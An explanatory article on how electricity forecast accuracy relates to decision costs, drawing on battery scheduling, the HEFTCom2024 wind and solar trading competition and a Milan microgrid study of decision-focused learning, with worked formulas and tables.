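Research on batteries supports the idea that a forecast's shape matters. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compared 192 price forecasts and found that MAE and root mean squared error were only weakly correlated with battery revenue. Measures of how well the forecast and actual price curves lined up were more strongly correlated with revenue.

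In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Alessandro Falezza also kept the decision method fixed. He ran 24,000 simulations with artificial price forecasts, controlling their rank correlation with the true prices. Above a rank correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.95, the battery earned at least 97% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast gave a rank correlation near zero and earned 33%.

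But his five benchmark forecasts, including the perfect one, ranked the same by MAE as by revenue. The artificial forecasts also had flatter prices than the real market, which made the battery trade more cautiously. With methods that kept the full price variation, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. The evidence therefore supports rank correlation better as an explanation of why level errors do little harm than as a reason to stop measuring MAE.

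As with the battery that lost a tenth of what it stored, a forecast that puts prices in the right order can still lead to a poor decision. In an example from Mukherjee and Panda, making the forecast more accurate makes the decision worse. A battery operator can buy at 5 and sell at 10, with trading costs of 4, for a profit of 1. Given a forecast of 7 and 14, the operator makes the trade. If the operator knows that prices can't exceed 10 and cuts the second forecast to 10, the mean squared error falls from 10 to 2. The order is still right, but the forecast gap of 3 no longer covers the trading costs, so the operator doesn't trade and misses the profit.

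The same can happen on a campus. A scheduler has to identify which slot has the lower load and calculate how many classes it can move there before that slot becomes the new peak.

### When an underestimate costs more and when it doesn't

Among the model forecasts, Abolghasemi and Bean found that underestimating the load went with higher costs. Among the scaled forecasts, raising the load in every slot usually cost more than lowering it by the same percentage. The two findings concern different kinds of error, so they don't contradict each other.

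Suppose the base load is 600 kW in each of three busy slots and 500 kW in one quiet slot. The scheduler must place 500 kW of activities, which it can divide freely among the four slots. Energy costs the same in every slot, so only the peak charge matters. With perfect knowledge, the scheduler adds 100 kW to each busy slot and 200 kW to the quiet one, for a peak of 700 kW.

| Forecast | Forecast loads (kW) | MAE | Actual peak | Regret |
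|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slot 50% too high | 900, 900, 900, 750 | 287.5 kW | 737.5 kW | $270 |
| Every slot 50% too low | 300, 300, 300, 250 | 287.5 kW | 712.5 kW | $88 |
| One busy slot 100 kW too low | 500, 600, 600, 500 | 25 kW | 775 kW | $553 |
| Quiet slot 100 kW too high | 600, 600, 600, 600 | 25 kW | 725 kW | $178 |

When the forecast is wrong in one slot, an underestimate costs about three times as much as an overestimate. The underestimate makes the slot look like a second quiet one, so the scheduler fills it with activities. If the forecast instead overestimates the quiet slot, the scheduler spreads the activities evenly and only misses a chance to lower the peak.

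When the percentage error is the same in every slot, an overestimate costs more than an underestimate. The overestimate makes the gap between busy and quiet slots look like 150 kW instead of 100 kW, so the scheduler moves an extra 12.5 kW out of each busy slot. The only quiet slot takes all of this extra load, which puts it 37.5 kW above its best level and sets the peak. With the underestimate, the scheduler moves too little load, but each busy slot ends up only 12.5 kW above its best level.

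This depends on having more busy slots than quiet ones. With one busy slot and three quiet ones, the uniform underestimate would cost more. Classes could take place only in office hours, when most slots are fairly busy. The example may therefore explain the pattern in the study, but a single instance cannot confirm it.

The models' underestimates were probably not uniform. EVERGi's forecast, for example, was too low during working hours, which distorted its shape by making busy slots look too much like quiet ones. A model that missed November's rise in load would also have a larger MAE, so we cannot tell from eight forecasts how much of the extra cost came from the direction of the errors and how much from their size.

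Bean had met a similar asymmetry in home batteries. Bean and Khan (2018), in *Using solar and load predictions in battery scheduling at the residential level*, explain that underestimating a household's load leaves the battery with too little charge, so the household must buy electricity at the peak price. Overestimating it leaves the battery too full, and the household may have to sell the surplus at the lower feed-in price. Mistakes were most expensive in peak periods, so in those periods they let the inverter respond to the actual load instead of following a fixed plan. The contest did not allow that, so teams had to allow for the asymmetry in advance.

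### Correcting the forecast before scheduling

Abolghasemi and Bean propose adjusting the finished forecast to allow for the unequal costs of forecasting too high and too low. This leaves the original model unchanged, so it is much easier than training a new one.

The idea comes from Khabibrakhmanov and colleagues (2016), in *On the usefulness of solar energy forecasting*. They start with squared error and represent an unequal cost as a small change to it. The Monash version uses terms in the first and third powers of the error. A simple cost of this kind, with e as the forecast minus the true load, is:

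`cost(e) = e² + a·e + b·e³`

The first and third powers of an error keep its sign, which squaring removes. If a is −20 and b is zero, the penalty for a forecast that is 50 kW too high is 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 units, while the penalty for one that is 50 kW too low is 3,500. The third power has most effect on large errors, so b can add a lot to the penalty for a big underestimate without changing the penalty for small errors much.

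The best correction follows from minimising the average cost. Suppose the original errors average zero, are symmetric and have variance σ². If b is small, the best amount to add to the forecast is approximately:

`correction = −(a + 3·b·σ²) ÷ 2`

With a at −20 and b at zero, the forecaster should add 10 kW. With a negative b, a less certain forecast needs a larger correction. The adjustment that Abolghasemi and Bean derive is linear in the forecast, so it has the general form:

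`adjusted forecast = c + d · original forecast`

This is simple to apply, but the evidence that it would lower the bill is weak. The parameters of the asymmetric cost were fitted to the same few forecasts used to judge it. Even so, the fitted measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the cost of the schedules, slightly below the 0.90 for plain MAE, which has no parameters to fit.

A linear correction with a positive d also keeps all the slots in the same order, so it can't fix a forecast that mistakes a busy slot for a quiet one. It could make the halved load a perfect forecast by doubling it, but the halved load already led to a fairly cheap schedule.

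In the four-slot example, the forecast that is 100 kW too low for one busy slot has a regret of $553. Adding 100 kW to all four slots does not change the schedule, so the regret stays the same. Although the forecast was too low, raising all of it by 50% increases the regret to $750, because the scheduler then relies even more on the slot that wrongly appears quiet.

Halving the same forecast lowers the regret to about $363. This makes the total error much larger, but it also makes the scheduler spread the activities more evenly. A linear adjustment can therefore help when the pattern in the forecast is unreliable, although it may need to shrink the forecast rather than raise it. When the pattern is right, shrinking the forecast increases the regret. Halving the true load, for example, gives a regret of $88.

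Correcting each building separately could help more, because it would change each one's contribution to the net load and so could change the order of the slots. A different correction for each time of day could raise only the slots that the model tends to underestimate. In the example, adding 100 kW to only the first slot removes all the regret. A model trained directly on cost can learn such differences from the data, and the forecaster in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) appears to have learned to avoid costly underestimates of load.

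A fair test would fit the correction to some months, apply it to forecasts for others, and rerun the scheduler with and without it. It would also need several sets of activities, because with larger or less flexible classes the same forecast error could lead the scheduler to fill a quiet slot or make no difference. The study's single instance can show that a large MAE need not lead to an expensive schedule, but not how far a campus should raise or lower its forecasts.

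## The 2024 contest in selling wind and solar power

The Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition of 2024 ran for 90 days, with a separate decision and payment for each half-hour. At Monash, every team planned for the same month, and one bad slot could set the peak charge. The 2024 competition is therefore a better test of whether accurate forecasts earn more money.

Each team acted as the seller of all the power from Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW wind farm in the North Sea, and from about 2.4 GW of solar panels in the east of England. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 teams took part and 24 finished. By 09:20 each morning, teams had to submit a forecast of output and a bid (the amount of energy they would sell) for every half-hour of the next day. The organisers simulated the trading by calculating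 what each bid would have earned at actual British prices.

Because the contest was live, nobody could tune an entry to the test data, but teams had to cope with surprises. On 19 January a cable fault reduced the power that Hornsea 1 could send ashore, and the organisers restarted the contest on 20 February to give teams time to adapt. The organisers' benchmark forecast did not account for the fault and finished with more than twice the winner's error. On 23 March the wind farm stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative, which no team had predicted.

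### How the organisers scored forecasts

Each forecast consisted of nine quantiles, from the level that output had a 10% chance of staying below to the level it had a 90% chance of staying below. The organisers used the pinball score, which weights errors differently in each direction. For a quantile forecast q with probability α, and actual output y, it is:

`α · (y − q)` if output is above the forecast

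`(1 − α) · (q − y)` if output is below the forecast

If a team's 90% quantile is 500 MWh and output is 600 MWh, the score is 90. If output is 400 MWh, the score is 10, because a 90% quantile should exceed output nine times out of ten. For the median, the score is half the absolute error, whether the forecast is too high or too low.

A team's final score was the average over all quantiles and half-hours, in megawatt-hours, and lower was better. The score was based on forecasts of total output, which the teams also had to sell, so it was more closely tied to revenue than the MASE at Monash was to the electricity bill.

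### The imbalance price

A wind farm's operator has to sell power before knowing how much the farm will produce. In the contest, teams sold the energy they bid at the day-ahead price. When actual output differed from the bid, they sold the surplus or bought the shortfall at the imbalance price.

The imbalance price is usually below the day-ahead price when the whole system has too much power, and above it when the system has too little. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) lists demand, renewable output, forecast errors and power-station outages among the influences on Britain's imbalance price. A trader can't know most of these the day before.

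Some markets set different imbalance prices for surpluses and shortfalls, so a seller usually loses by deviating from its bid in either direction. Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026), in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, note that researchers commonly treat bidding in such markets as a newsvendor problem. Britain has a single imbalance price, so a deviation can be profitable and a seller may earn more by bidding something other than its forecast.

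Large deviations also move the price. The organisers lowered a team's imbalance price by £0.07 for each megawatt-hour of surplus and raised it by the same amount for each megawatt-hour of shortfall. They estimated this figure from recent market data and acknowledged that the real relationship is neither linear nor certain.

### Deriving the best bid

With x as the bid, y as actual output, D as the day-ahead price and S as the imbalance price, a team's revenue for a half-hour was:

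`revenue = x·D + (y − x)·(S − 0.07·(y − x))`

Writing u for the surplus, y − x, gives:

`revenue = y·D + u·(S − D) − 0.07·u²`

The first term is what the team earns by bidding exactly its output. The second is the gain from selling u at the imbalance price instead, and the third is the cost of moving that price against itself. Revenue is highest where its slope with respect to u, which is (S − D) − 0.14·u, equals zero. The best surplus is therefore (S − D) ÷ 0.14, and:

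`best bid = y − (S − D) ÷ 0.14`

The difference S − D is the price spread. Suppose output is 600 MWh, the day-ahead price is £60 per MWh and the imbalance price is £67, a spread of £7. Bidding 600 MWh earns £36,000. The best bid is 550 MWh, which earns £33,000. The team sells the remaining 50 MWh at £63.50 per MWh, because its surplus lowers the imbalance price by £3.50. The total is £36,175, a gain of £175 for the half-hour.

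Holding back 100 MWh would gain nothing, since the imbalance price would fall to £60, and holding back more would lose money. If the spread were −£7, the team should instead sell 50 MWh more than it produces, for the same gain of £175. (Browell and colleagues later put a minus sign in front of the best surplus, but this is a slip that contradicts their own revenue formula.)

The regret from any other bid is:

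`regret = 0.07 · (bid − best bid)²`

Missing the best bid by 10 MWh costs £7, and missing it by 100 MWh costs £700. Because regret grows with the square of the miss, the bid with the lowest average regret is the best bid averaged over the possible outcomes. That average equals expected output minus (expected spread ÷ 0.14), so a team needs to forecast only the expected output and the expected spread. At Monash, averages were not enough because of the peak charge.

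Two forecast errors of the same size can cost different amounts. Suppose a team bids its forecast, which is 100 MWh too high. If the spread is −£7, the best bid was 50 MWh above output, and the regret is £175. If the spread is +£7, the best bid was 50 MWh below output, and the regret rises to £1,575. The more expensive case is also the more likely one when other traders make the same mistake, because if everyone expects more wind than arrives, the whole system is short and the imbalance price rises.

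### Accuracy and revenue

| Team | Pinball score | Forecasting place | Revenue | Trading place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 MWh | 1 | £88.88m | 1 |
| Rnt | 24.64 MWh | 3 | £88.29m | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 MWh | 4 | £88.18m | 3 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 MWh | 2 | £88.07m | 4 |
| sukantabasu | 27.04 MWh | 7 | £87.83m | 5 |
| BridgeForCast | 25.34 MWh | 5 | £87.67m | 6 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 MWh | 12 | £87.64m | 7 |
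| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 MWh | 6 | £85.71m | 13 |

The team SVK won both tracks. The contest's official page, IEEE DataPort's *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* (2024), lists the team's members as Jon Olauson, Olle Viotti and Jakob Huss of Svenska kraftnät, which runs Sweden's transmission grid.

Across the 24 finishers, the rank correlation between forecasting and trading results is 0.91, compared with 0.64 between accuracy and cost for the seven shortlisted Monash teams. Some of the 2024 correlation comes from weak entries that did badly at both tasks, but it is still high, at 0.74, among the 13 best forecasters.

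Browell and colleagues fitted a line to the better forecasters' results, leaving out LSEG as an outlier. Each 1 MWh improvement in the pinball score was associated with about £0.18m more revenue (95% confidence interval £0.11m to £0.25m).

Better forecasters may also have been better traders, so the line doesn't prove that a team would earn £0.18m more for each megawatt-hour it cut from its pinball score. But a rough check that keeps the bidding rule the same and changes only the forecast gives a similar figure. The organisers calculate that bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0m. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes GEB's entry and replays the contest period with the team's finished models. Bidding the median forecast earned £87.62m, and the forecasts had a pinball score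 of 24.3 MWh. The difference of £4.4m, divided by 24.3, is about £0.18m per megawatt-hour. The true relationship is probably not a straight line, since regret grows with the square of the error.

Fewer things could also go wrong between forecast and decision than at Monash. Once a team had estimated output and the spread, it could calculate its bid with one line of arithmetic, so nobody gained from a faster computer or a better solver. A poor strategy could still reduce a team's earnings. LSEG's forecast was almost as accurate as GEB's, but LSEG earned £2.47m less from its bids.

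### How Rnt came second with its median forecast

Rnt mostly bid its median forecast and did not try to profit from the spread. UI BUD generally did the same with a more accurate forecast, but earned £0.22m less.

Browell and colleagues suggest that Rnt's forecast errors were less correlated with the rest of the market's. Most leading teams fed standard weather forecasts into decision trees. Rnt built its own AI weather model from sources that included weather stations, radar and satellite images, and used neural networks to turn the results into power forecasts. If its errors differed from other traders', it would less often have been short of power when the whole system was short.

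The evidence for this is fairly thin. Rnt's imbalance was on the profitable side of the spread in 48.9% of half-hours, two percentage points more than for other teams that bid their medians. UI BUD also tended to forecast too much output, which may explain part of the difference in revenue.

### How SVK predicted the bid itself

SVK trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the best bid directly, so it didn't need a separate forecast of the spread. The team knew the output and both prices for past half-hours, so it could calculate what the best bid would have been in each one and train the model on those bids. The model's inputs were the team's output forecasts, the calendar and average past prices.

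This suits the contest's revenue formula unusually well. Regret is the squared error in the predicted best bid multiplied by 0.07, so the model with the lowest squared error also has the lowest regret. Decision-focused learning usually needs a special loss function, but here ordinary regression is enough if it predicts the best bid instead of output.

SVK's model moved the bid away from the median forecast in the right direction only 56.0% of the time. Over about 4,300 half-hours, this still added more than £500,000 to the team's revenue.

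GEB used a simpler method, which it adopted partway through the contest. It averaged the spread at each time of day over the previous two months and put the result into the formula for the best bid. In their replay, Pu and colleagues compared this with other ways of bidding:

| Bid | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Median output forecast | £87.62m |
| Mean output forecast | £87.63m |
| Mean forecast, adjusted for one average spread | £87.51m |
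| Mean forecast, adjusted for the previous day's spread at that time | £87.64m |
| Mean forecast, adjusted for the average spread at that time of day | £88.00m |
| Neural network trained on trading loss | £88.12m |

The previous day's spread was too erratic to help much. Averaging over two months removed most of the noise but kept the daily pattern, which was worth nearly £0.4m.

The neural network, which Pu and colleagues tested as a later improvement, earned another £0.12m. Its training loss was a longer form of the regret formula, so the idea is close to SVK's. A network with the same inputs, trained to predict only the spread, earned £87.76m. If the output forecast were right on average for every combination of inputs, the two networks would have the same ideal bids. The extra revenue may therefore have come from correcting biases in the output forecast, which a separate output model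 could also do. In a six-month test on 2023 data, the network trained on trading loss again came first and the time-of-day average second, so their lead in the contest period was probably not due to chance.

### What strategic bidding was worth

Only SVK, GEB and Ihubex gained more than £500,000 by departing from their median forecasts. No other team gained more than about £150,000.

The organisers equate £500,000 with a forecast improvement of more than 10%. At £0.18m per megawatt-hour of pinball score, £500,000 corresponds to 2.8 MWh, or 11% of a score of 25 MWh. The ends of the confidence interval give 8% and 18%, so the comparison is rough. Still, a team that already has a good forecast might gain more from spending a few weeks on bidding than from trying to cut its forecast error by another 10%.

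Strategic bidding earned SVK about half a million pounds. This was less than 0.6% of any leading team's revenue, but it affected the ranking. SVK beat Rnt by £0.59m, and without strategic bidding its lead would have been under £0.1m. Ihubex came twelfth in forecasting and seventh in trading.

Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026), in *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*, nevertheless attribute their trading win mainly to accurate forecasts, while noting that they earned more than the trend predicted. That seems fair, because Ihubex got a similar boost from strategic bidding but had a much less accurate forecast and finished £1.24m behind SVK.

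### Why £105.2m was not a realistic target

SVK earned £88.9m. Bidding a perfect output forecast would have earned £92.0m, about £3m more, and Browell and colleagues calculate that perfect decisions would have earned £105.2m, another £13m. These differences don't necessarily show how much the teams could have gained from better forecasts and how much from better decisions.

But the £105.2m also depends on perfect forecasts, because calculating the best bid requires output and both prices, none of which anyone knew at 09:20 the day before. From the revenue formula, the best bid earns more than bidding exact output by:

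`(S − D)² ÷ 0.28`

For this to add up to £13.2m over the contest, the typical spread (its root mean square) must have been about £29. A spread of that size moves the best bid by more than 200 MWh, up or down depending on whether the system is short or has a surplus. Most of the £13.2m came from knowing which it would be in each half-hour. Pu and colleagues consider the market's imbalances almost impossible to predict a day ahead. Their best method gained £0.5m over the median bid, about 4% of the £13.2m.

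Even £92.0m is an odd benchmark, because no weather forecast will be perfect, and a trader who had a perfect one could earn more by also adjusting for the average spread. A more useful benchmark for a company deciding where to invest is the most a trader could earn with the information available at the time of bidding. Nobody can calculate that from the results, and it may not be far above what SVK earned.

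### The risk of selling more than you produce

Most teams that bid strategically sold slightly more energy than they produced, up to 4% more in Ihubex's case. They usually bought back the difference at a slightly lower price than they had sold it for. But when the whole system was short of energy, they had to buy at a very high price.

Danish prices show that a bet that usually makes money can still lose money on average. In western Denmark after a market change in March 2025, Heiser and colleagues found that the day-ahead price exceeded the balancing price, Denmark's equivalent of the imbalance price, by a median of €16.7 per megawatt-hour. The mean difference was −€3.3 because of occasional extreme balancing prices. Selling 100 MWh too much would have made €1,670 in the median period but lost €330 on average, even before counting any effect on the price. The median is misleading here, as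 it was for the buyer who compared a fixed price with a slot that is usually cheap.

SVK took on some extra risk, though how much depends on the measure. In the worst 5% of half-hours, SVK lost at least £591 and Rnt at least £43. But the average loss in those half-hours was £4,547 for SVK and £4,657 for Rnt, so bidding the median did not protect Rnt from the worst outcomes. SVK's average revenue was over £20,000 per half-hour, so these losses are small for a large company. A trader with less capital, or one facing a longer run of shortages than occurred that spring, might not consider them small.

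Heiser and colleagues limit the risk by bidding the output forecast unless a model predicts with high confidence which price will be higher. When it does, a second rule, trained on profit and worst-case losses, sets how far the bid departs from the forecast. The method raised average profit by at most about 7%, for a wind farm with an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen. The gains were largest when the market had changed little since the training period. SVK's approach also depends on a stable market, because past best bids are useful examples only while the daily pattern of spreads lasts.

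### Why a timetable is harder to predict than a bid

The Monash winners used an optimiser to find the timetable from six forecasts. SVK did not need an optimiser when it bid, because it had already trained its model on thousands of past best bids.

Bidding is easy for a model to learn partly because good examples take little computation to produce. The contest's historical data covered about 58,000 half-hours, and the formula gives the exact best bid for each of them. For Monash, a team would have to solve a month-long timetabling problem to produce each example, and the solvers there often stopped well short of a proven best schedule. Five years of readings would provide only 60 months. The list of classes could also change from month to month, so the model would have to learn how to schedule activities it had never seen.

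Bids can also be averaged. If the best bid is equally likely to be 400 or 600 MWh, a regression model will predict 500 MWh, which is the right answer under squared regret. But if the best time for a class is equally likely to be 9:00 or 15:00, the average is noon, which might be the busiest time of the day. A model could predict a probability for each start time instead, but choosing the most likely time for each class separately could put 20 classes in the same slot and create a new peak.

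A small mistake in a bid is harmless because the bid only has to lie between 0 and 1,800 MWh, and bids for different half-hours do not constrain each other. A predicted timetable, however, can become unusable if a single class is off by an hour, since that may leave too few rooms or put a laboratory session before the lecture it depends on. Repairing the timetable would itself be a difficult scheduling problem.

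Predicting decisions directly has worked for other kinds of bidding. *General Track Winner (Dsat2) Presentation*, by Chiappa and Gangopadhyay, describes an entry to an advertising auction contest. The entry calculated near-optimal bids with full knowledge of a campaign, then trained an agent to imitate them using only the information available at the time of bidding. The entry came first in the official phase and sixth in the final.

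Some links between decisions are manageable too. How an electrolyser runs in one period can restrict what it does in the next, and Heiser and colleagues include its operating limits when they train their bidding rules. The electrolyser's output can vary continuously, so a slightly wrong decision is usually easy to adjust, whereas a class has to start at one time or another.

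## A Milan microgrid whose forecaster was trained on cost

SVK could train its bidding model with ordinary regression because a formula gave the best bid for every past half-hour. Battery scheduling rarely has such a formula, since the best time to charge depends on prices, load and solar output over the whole day. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, an October 2026 study by Marios Saleptsis and three colleagues, puts the optimiser inside the training process. In simulations of a small microgrid in Milan, this cut costs by 3.78% with a large grid connection and by 30.60% with a small one, although the forecasts became less accurate. Both savings depend on an assumed penalty for unmet demand.

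### A battery plan fixed a day ahead

The microgrid, at the Politecnico di Milano, has 23.5 kW of solar panels, a battery with 35 kWh of usable capacity and one connection to the public grid. Its load averages less than 5 kW but can reach 25 kW. The researchers used solar readings from the site and, for the load, scaled down the demand of 52 car-charging stations in a workplace car park at JPL, a NASA laboratory in California.

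Each day, an optimiser takes the known electricity prices and forecasts of load and solar output for the next day's 96 quarter-hours. It schedules the battery's charging and discharging to minimise total cost, counting electricity purchases and sales, battery wear and a penalty for wasted solar power. Planned supply must equal forecast demand in every quarter-hour.

The battery plan is fixed the next day. A second optimisation problem uses the actual load and solar output to adjust the other quantities, mainly how much power the site buys or sells. If the grid connection is at capacity, the site has to shed load, leaving some demand unserved. Shedding costs €4 per kilowatt-hour, while buying electricity costs €0.23 on average.

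The day-ahead problem does not include this penalty and assumes the forecast is correct, so spare capacity on the connection has no value in it. Suppose the forecast load for a cheap slot at night is 2 kW. With a 40 kW connection, the optimiser can use the other 38 kW to charge the battery. If the cars then draw 5 kW, the site needs 43 kW and sheds 3 kW for a quarter of an hour, which costs €3.

### Passing the cost back through the optimiser

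Neural networks learn from gradients. For each slot, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the forecast rose slightly, then adjusts the network to lower the loss. With squared error, this takes simple algebra. When the loss is the cost of the day, the forecast matters only through the battery plan, so the program multiplies two effects:

`change in cost per kW of forecast = change in cost per kW of charging × change in charging per kW of forecast`

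In the example, reducing the charging power by one kilowatt would avoid a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of shedding and save €1. Raising the load forecast by one kilowatt makes the optimiser plan that reduction. The gradient is therefore about −€1 per kilowatt, so training raises the forecast.

Now suppose the forecast is 6 kW, or 1 kW too high. The battery charges more slowly than it could have, and the site buys the missing quarter of a kilowatt-hour in the next-cheapest slot. If electricity costs €0.02 more per kilowatt-hour there, the mistake costs half a cent. An underestimate of the same size costs 200 times as much, so a forecaster trained on cost will tend to predict too much load in such slots.

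In a slot where the plan stays well below the connection's limit, a slightly different load forecast usually changes only the planned purchases. The battery plan stays the same, so the gradient is zero.

The program finds such effects for a whole day at once by differentiating the optimiser's optimality conditions, which are equations that hold at the best solution of a convex problem. A problem is convex if the average of any two allowed plans is also allowed and costs no more than the average of their costs. Under these equations, no small allowed change lowers the cost, and each binding constraint has a shadow price, which is the saving from relaxing it by one unit. When the forecast changes slightly, the plan and the shadow prices must change so that the equations still hold.

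Xu and Teng (2026), in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, show that under certain regularity conditions only the binding constraints matter. For a problem with linear constraints and a linear or quadratic cost, the changes then solve a set of linear equations:

`P·dz + Gᵀ·dλ = −dq`

`G·dz = dh`

Here dz is the change in the plan and dλ is the change in the shadow prices. P holds the quadratic part of the cost, and G contains the coefficients of the binding constraints. The forecast affects the equations through dq, the change in the linear costs, and dh, the change in the constraint limits. In the night-time example, under the second equation, load and charging must still add up to 40 kW, so one more kilowatt of forecast load leaves one less for the battery.

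Both Milan problems are linear, so P is zero. The best plan of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans, and several corners can tie. Xu and Teng warn that the gradient may then not be unique, which can make training unstable. Having the load and solar forecasts in the Milan constraints helps, because a small change in a forecast moves the corner itself. If the price were the unknown, a small change in its forecast would usually leave the plan at the same corner, and the gradient would be zero.

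Saleptsis and colleagues first train the network on squared error, because a network with random weights forecasts so poorly that the cost gradients can be large and erratic. Squared error also trains the network on every slot, including those where cost gives no gradient. Once the forecasts are reasonable, the researchers train on cost alone.

This takes much more computing than ordinary training, because the program has to solve and differentiate both problems many times for every training day. The Milan problems are small, but on a test grid with 118 nodes, Xu and Teng found that one pass through the training data took almost 39 minutes with the software the Milan study used. Their own program, which drops the constraints that do not bind and can use faster solvers, took just under 10 minutes.

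### Less accurate forecasts, lower costs

The researchers used 320 days for training, 80 for deciding when to stop training and 64 for the final test. They forecast load and solar output with separate recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Each network used the previous three days to forecast the next day. While training one network on cost, the researchers gave the optimiser the true values of the other series.

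They repeated the experiment with grid limits of 40 and 18 kW. The root mean squared error (RMSE) in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, which puts it back into kilowatts:

| | 40 kW, trained on squared error | 40 kW, trained on cost | 18 kW, trained on squared error | 18 kW, trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load RMSE | 3.73 kW | 4.43 kW | 3.73 kW | 4.01 kW |
| Solar RMSE | 1.04 kW | 1.09 kW | 1.04 kW | 1.60 kW |
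| Load shed | 20.4 kWh | 0 kWh | 279.4 kWh | 33.5 kWh |
| Cost over 64 days | €1,886.66 | €1,815.26 | €2,859.49 | €1,984.47 |
| Cost with perfect forecasts | €1,754.52 | €1,754.52 | €1,771.68 | €1,771.68 |

With perfect forecasts, the smaller connection adds only €17 to the cost. With imperfect forecasts it is expensive because it leaves less room for error. The battery takes longer to charge through an 18 kW connection, so more slots have no spare capacity. The load alone can also exceed 18 kW, and the battery then has to be discharging.

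Most of the benefit came from the load forecaster. With the 40 kW connection, replacing only that network saved €69 of the €71. The solar forecaster mattered more with the 18 kW connection than with the 40 kW one. At 18 kW, replacing it alone saved €470, replacing the load forecaster alone saved €772, and replacing both saved €875.

With the larger connection, training on cost gave a lower bill on only 24 of the 64 days. The cautious forecasts it produced cost slightly more on most days but saved much more on a few bad ones. That is a reasonable trade, but the saving could have been noticeably different over another two months. With the 18 kW connection, the cost-trained forecasts were cheaper on 46 days.

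### What happens with a different penalty

With the 40 kW connection, the baseline shed 20.4 kWh of load, which cost about €81 at the penalty of €4 per kilowatt-hour. This exceeds the €71 saving, so without the penalty the squared-error forecasts would have been about €10 cheaper than the cost-trained ones.

The published figures are enough to work out the saving at other penalties, if both forecasters stay the same:

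| Penalty per kWh shed | Saving with 40 kW | Saving with 18 kW |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | €10 | €137 |
| €2 | €31 | €383 |
| €4 | €71 | €875 |
| €10 | €194 | €2,350 |

The saving disappears if the penalty falls below about €0.49 per kilowatt-hour with the larger connection or €0.44 with the smaller one. Retraining the forecaster on the lower penalty would make it less cautious, which might preserve some of the saving.

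Whether €4 is reasonable depends on what loses power. It could be far too low for a hospital or a cold store, but the load here is workplace car charging, and a car parked all day can usually charge a little later. A short delay may well cost the car's owner less than 49 cents per kilowatt-hour.

With the 40 kW connection, the site also has no physical reason to shed load. The cars never draw more than 25 kW, so the connection can overload only while the battery is charging. A controller could slow the battery's charging for a few minutes. The battery would then store about 20 kWh less over the two months, and the site would have to buy that energy later. The squared-error forecasts would have given the lower bill unless this replacement energy cost more than about €0.49 per kilowatt-hour, over twice the average purchase price.

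The 3.78% saving therefore comes mostly from not letting the battery respond to the actual load. Saleptsis and colleagues acknowledge that their battery plan cannot change during the day and suggest updating it as a next step. The 18 kW result is harder to attribute to the fixed plan, because charging the battery more slowly would not let an 18 kW connection serve a 25 kW load. But some of that shedding probably also happened while the battery was charging, and a flexible battery would have avoided it.

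### A baseline with no safety margin

The study compares the forecaster trained on cost only with a squared-error forecast that the optimiser treats as certain. Saleptsis and colleagues did not test a quantile forecast, a safety margin or stochastic optimisation. They argue that scenario-based methods scale poorly and that planning for the worst case tends to be too cautious, but they did not test either on their microgrid.

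The penalty makes the mean a poor forecast to plan with. In the night-time slot, an underestimate cost €1 per kilowatt and an overestimate cost half a cent. By the newsvendor rule, an operator who knew the penalty should plan for the load that demand stays below with probability 1 ÷ 1.005, or about 99.5%.

The operator could allow for it in much simpler ways. One is to plan as if the connection were 36 kW instead of 40 kW, which would have prevented the 3 kW of shedding in the example. The operator could use the 80 validation days to set the size of this margin, without changing the forecaster. Another is to use stochastic optimisation and include the €4 penalty in the day-ahead problem. With 96 slots and no yes-or-no choices, the problem would still be a small linear program.

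The study therefore shows that training on cost is better than ignoring the penalty, but not that it is better than a fixed margin, which could be added in an afternoon. Training on cost might still do better, because it can learn which hours need a large margin and which need none. But a fixed margin could achieve most of the saving, so an organisation should try one before it builds a differentiable optimiser.

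### Gains against stronger baselines

Other recent energy studies suggest that the gain is smaller when the baseline already allows for uncertainty. *An End-to-End Approach for Microgrid Probabilistic Forecasting and Robust Operation* (Cao and Xu, 2025) reports savings of up to 18% in simulated microgrids. That comparison changes both the forecasting model and the loss function, but the paper also gives intermediate results. On the smaller of two networks, a better probabilistic forecaster cut the daily net cost from $5,127 to $4,536. Adding the decision cost to the forecaster's training loss reduced the daily net cost further, to $4,205.

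Training on cost therefore saved 7.3%, and 4.7% on the larger network. This is better evidence for the method than the Milan result with the 40 kW connection, because the two versions compared here used the same forecasting model and robust optimiser.

Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, used real data from European grids to study how much wind and solar power to count on in the next hour when any shortage carries a high charge. Training models on cost saved 2.82% to 5.19%, even though one of them scored 18.5% worse on a measure of probabilistic accuracy.

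When Manoharan doubled the shortage price, the percentage gain from training on cost fell from 3.31% to 2.76%. The total cost also rises with the shortage price, so the saving in money may have changed less. Both models always used the predicted mean minus one standard deviation as the amount to count on, whatever the prices. The best amount is a quantile that depends on the prices, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a poorly chosen margin. Tuning the margin for the accuracy-trained model would have tested this.

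Manoharan also discusses a similar study by Zhou and colleagues, whose combined method saved only 0.80 to 2.02%. One suggested reason is that their optimiser already planned for a range of possible outcomes and could correct some errors later, which left less to gain from the forecaster.

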